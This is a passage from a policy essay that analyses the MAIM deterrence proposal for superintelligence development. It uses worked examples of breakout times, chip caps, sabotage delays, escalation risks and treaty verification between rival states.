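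Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, while under nuclear deterrence it threatens to punish an attack after it happens. A state relying on MAIM therefore doesn't need weapons that could survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody can tell who was responsible. They hope the threat will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement with better verification.

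Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to make the threat steadier by agreeing on a ladder of responses, discussing which projects they would find intolerable, and accepting inspections. They say governments should avoid protecting their data centres in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors.

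### How much time the threat needs

Barnett and Scher point out that sabotage can work only if the other states detect a breakout and act before it succeeds. In the running example, they need three months to detect a secret violation and four to respond. They could therefore stop A if a cap had lengthened its breakout time to 13 months, but not if A were uncapped and needed only 1.2 months.

The difference between A's and B's breakout times doesn't affect this result. If A needed eight months to break out and B needed 13, each could still stop the other's secret project. The threat of sabotage can therefore replace equal breakout times, but every party's breakout time must still be at least seven months.

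Faster detection and response would lower the minimum and let A keep more chips:

| Detection time | Response time | Minimum breakout time | Most chips A could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | 167,000 |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 333,000 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 1 million |
| 1 month | 1 week | about 1.25 months | 4 million |

Even in the last row, A's current five million chips would let it finish a day or two before the others acted. If the forbidden capability needed only a tenth of the assumed computation, every figure in the last column would also be a tenth as large.

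B could respond within a week only if its leaders had decided beforehand what to do, and they would have little time to check whether a report was wrong. Escalating gradually also takes time. Suppose B allows a month for each step, to let A back down before the next. If B detects a violation after three months and A needs 13 months to break out, B has time for several steps. Against an uncapped A, B doesn't have time for even one, so it would have to begin with a severe attack or act before A had done anything wrong.

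The red line at an intelligence recursion raises the same problem. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that a recursion could move too quickly for rivals to detect and respond to it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years, but the threat would work for only part of that range. If the recursion took a year, the other parties would have five months to spare, but if it took six months, it would finish a month before they could stop it.

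MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals can monitor these more easily and would begin responding long before a recursion started, but the parties would give up some benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier red lines may be necessary, and say inspections would help states commit to them.

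A limit on chips might not be enough if a state already had AI systems that could automate research. Barnett and Scher think that breakout times could then be very short even with little computing power, and that states might have to delete those systems.

### Delay and denial

If sabotage arrives in time, it may still only slow the project down. Suppose A has 83,000 chips and a 13-month breakout time, and B's sabotage takes effect after seven months, when A has done half of its computing. If A can't replace lost chips, the results are:

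| Damage | When A finishes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A loses a month but no chips or saved work | month 14 | 1 month |
| A loses half its chips but keeps its saved work | month 19 | 6 months |
| A loses half its chips and its saved work | month 31 | 18 months |
| A loses nine-tenths of its chips but keeps its saved work | month 67 | 54 months |

According to MIRI's essay, most sabotage would probably only cause a delay. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. The essay acknowledges that this is a limited sample. A six-month delay could still be useful if governments spent it negotiating, but it wouldn't deter a leader who expected to dominate the world afterwards.

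Soon after the proposal appeared, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They point out that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might carry on and hope to escape sabotage.

How well the threat of sabotage deters racing depends on how sabotage would leave the state that raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates the case for racing, which it rejects, by giving a state 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races and 2 if both do. The paper intends only the order of these numbers to count, but their sizes serve here as an illustration. Suppose a state that races alone and is sabotaged ends up with 3, the same as if neither side had raced. Any chance of escaping sabotage then makes racing worthwhile.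 If it ends up with 2 instead, racing is worthwhile only if the chance of successful sabotage is below 50 per cent.

The threat therefore has to make A stand to lose more than the project itself. Sabotage would also waste A's investment, and MIRI's essay accepts that cautious leaders might not risk that. Attacks on other targets would do A more harm, but they would also make war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow its research. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods could push it towards safer ones. If it refused to negotiate and kept strengthening its defences, its rivals would also have better evidence of its intentions. These are good reasons to expect the threat to help somewhat, but a state relying on it would still need another way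 to stop A in the end.

### Who can sabotage whom

States also differ in their ability to sabotage, and the state with more chips may not be better at it. Suppose A can detect a secret project in B within three months, while B needs six months to detect one in A, and both need four months to respond. B's breakout time must then be at least seven months and A's at least ten. B needs three months of set-up and A needs one, which leaves four months of computing for B and nine for A. If the project takes one million chip-months, B could keep 250,000 chips and A about 111,000. If A were as easy to watch as B, it could keep about 167,000. A state that is harder to watch therefore needs a lower cap, unless it agrees to inspections that make it easier to watch.

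A also has to find a project before it can sabotage it. If B spreads 50,000 hidden chips over many sites, an informant might reveal the project without knowing where the chips are. B would need 23 months to finish, three for set-up and 20 for computing, but A couldn't use that time for sabotage unless it found the sites. Otherwise, A could race ahead or threaten something else that B values.

A's large data centres are easier targets for now. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect that a determined state could move its work underground, spread it over several sites or rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take a long time. Both claims are plausible, and together they suggest that B's ability to stop A would decline over the years. A's growing lead in AI might also improve its cyber defences, so B could lose its ability to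 interfere just as A neared a breakout.

Repeated sabotage could speed up this decline. Barnett and Scher worry that each side would learn from earlier attacks until no effective method was left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that if covert sabotage stopped being possible, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack, which would make it dangerously unstable.

States with little AI of their own to lose could still threaten others. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because it can't compete in AI by other means. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing the rival's models. An agreement between the United States and China would do little to reassure Russia unless Russia could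 also check that both were complying.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a state's allies would have good reason to fear that it might lose control of a superintelligence. But a country that depends on the United States for its defence could hardly threaten to damage American data centres. It would have to rely on persuasion, or on China's threat of sabotage, which it may not want to strengthen. A small state like C may have no means of sabotage at all, and could become a target if it hosted another country's chips.

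China might also try to steal American models, which Wildeford and Delaney think it could do now. A commenter on their article who defended MAIM suggested that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. That may be true, but theft would also shorten China's breakout time and create a second copy of a dangerous model that someone could misuse or lose control of.

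### Escalation and unclear red lines

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a nuclear-armed state would carry out the threat. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States warned that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would risk nuclear war even with a cyberattack, a low step on the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja credit the same kind of warning with protecting the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response, and conclude that vague red lines can work. But if the warning deters attacks on the grid, it could also deter the attacks on data centres that MAIM depends on.

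A state also has to know when to act. AI systems become more capable gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is a single event. Wildeford and Delaney warn that the leader could advance in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments can explain their limits as development continues, and that a mild act of sabotage can itself warn the other side. Sabotage works as a warning only if the target recognises it and knows who did it. An attack that looks like a technical fault may slow a project, but no one learns the attacker's limits from it.

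Rivals could also misjudge how far a project has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's creators acknowledge. Rehman and colleagues fear that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the danger exists but attribute it to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They are probably right that it would exist without MAIM, but a government that has publicly promised to act would find it harder to ignore a doubtful report.

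Delaney estimates that all this has about a 25 per cent chance of working, which he gets by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

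Delaney's 25 per cent is the chance that the threat slows AI development by six months or more and the United States also gives up building superintelligence alone. He describes it as the chance of the delay only, but that chance is 42 per cent on his own figures, because his second step already includes the delay. He treats the three steps as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected strong retaliation. The estimates are personal judgements, but they are more useful than a general claim that MAIM would or wouldn't work, because critics can say which step they doubt.

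A one-in-four chance that sabotage makes the leader stop is weak protection for B. The threat could still affect A's choices, since A would have to consider the larger chance of an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could instead protect its data centres, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. This strategy would leave B much worse off, because detection would take longer and a response would be more dangerous.

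Other RAND work looks for stability without threats of preventive war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare for rivals' AI-enabled military abilities instead of trying to win or slow the race. Resilience doesn't lengthen anyone's breakout time, but it could make a successful breakout less harmful to the other states. It might also reduce the reward for racing alone, the 4 in the earlier payoffs. It offers much less protection if the main danger is that the winner loses control of its system.

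### Sabotage with and without a treaty

The same threat would work differently if the parties had first agreed on limits:

| | Without a treaty | To enforce a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for sabotage | A project looks like a bid for dominance | A state has broken a rule that it accepted |
| Source of evidence | Mostly spying | Inspections and chip registers as well as spying |
| A's breakout time | 1.2 months | 13 months under the matched caps |
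| What A gets for stopping | Perhaps nothing | The other parties accept limits too |

The treaty would partly settle who the aggressor is. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that its rivals would be defending themselves. Without a treaty, each side can sincerely believe its own version. If A had signed a limit and then exceeded it, B could argue much more convincingly to other governments and its own people that A was the aggressor.

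It is less clear whether the threat of sabotage can bring about the treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that states could use it to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it needs the inspections to detect. It would have to threaten something else, which brings back the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with spying and add inspections later, as the fear of an uncontrolled race makes cooperation more attractive. They also argue that wary governments wouldn't accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

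This is a reasonable account of why governments might start negotiating, but A's breakout time would still be 1.2 months. The negotiations would have to lengthen that time before B could rely on the threat of sabotage. Until then, A's leaders would know that sabotage would probably come too late.

A treaty could also preserve each side's ability to intervene. Barnett and Scher note that a 1972 treaty limited missile defences because strong defences might have undermined nuclear deterrence. They suggest that an AI agreement could similarly ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Delaney adds that a government that wants to keep sabotage possible could place data centres in remote areas, away from important military and civilian sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

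Leaving data centres open to rivals can also let in other intruders. Barnett and Scher explain that security must be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and intervene. Defences that stop only some intruders would be hard to build. Inspectors and agreed shut-off devices would let rival governments see and intervene with less need for weak security.

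The parties would also have to promise not to sabotage permitted work. If B kept interfering with A's ordinary AI projects, A would gain little by obeying the limits and would have a good reason to hide its chips. MIRI's tabletop exercises suggest that governments might find constant covert interference tempting.

Even a treaty that prevented a bid for dominance could leave other dangers. Barnett and Scher warn that if the United States and China somehow convinced each other that neither sought dominance, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. Neither would then have a reason to sabotage the other. The treaty would have to limit the dangerous systems themselves, whatever their owners intended.

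The parties also need a plan for the months after an attack. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. A would probably expel inspectors too. In the earlier example, B destroys half of A's chips after seven months, and A needs another 12 months to finish. If inspectors remained, the others could detect the renewed project in three months and respond four months later. Without inspectors, detection might take nine months, and the second response would come a month too late.
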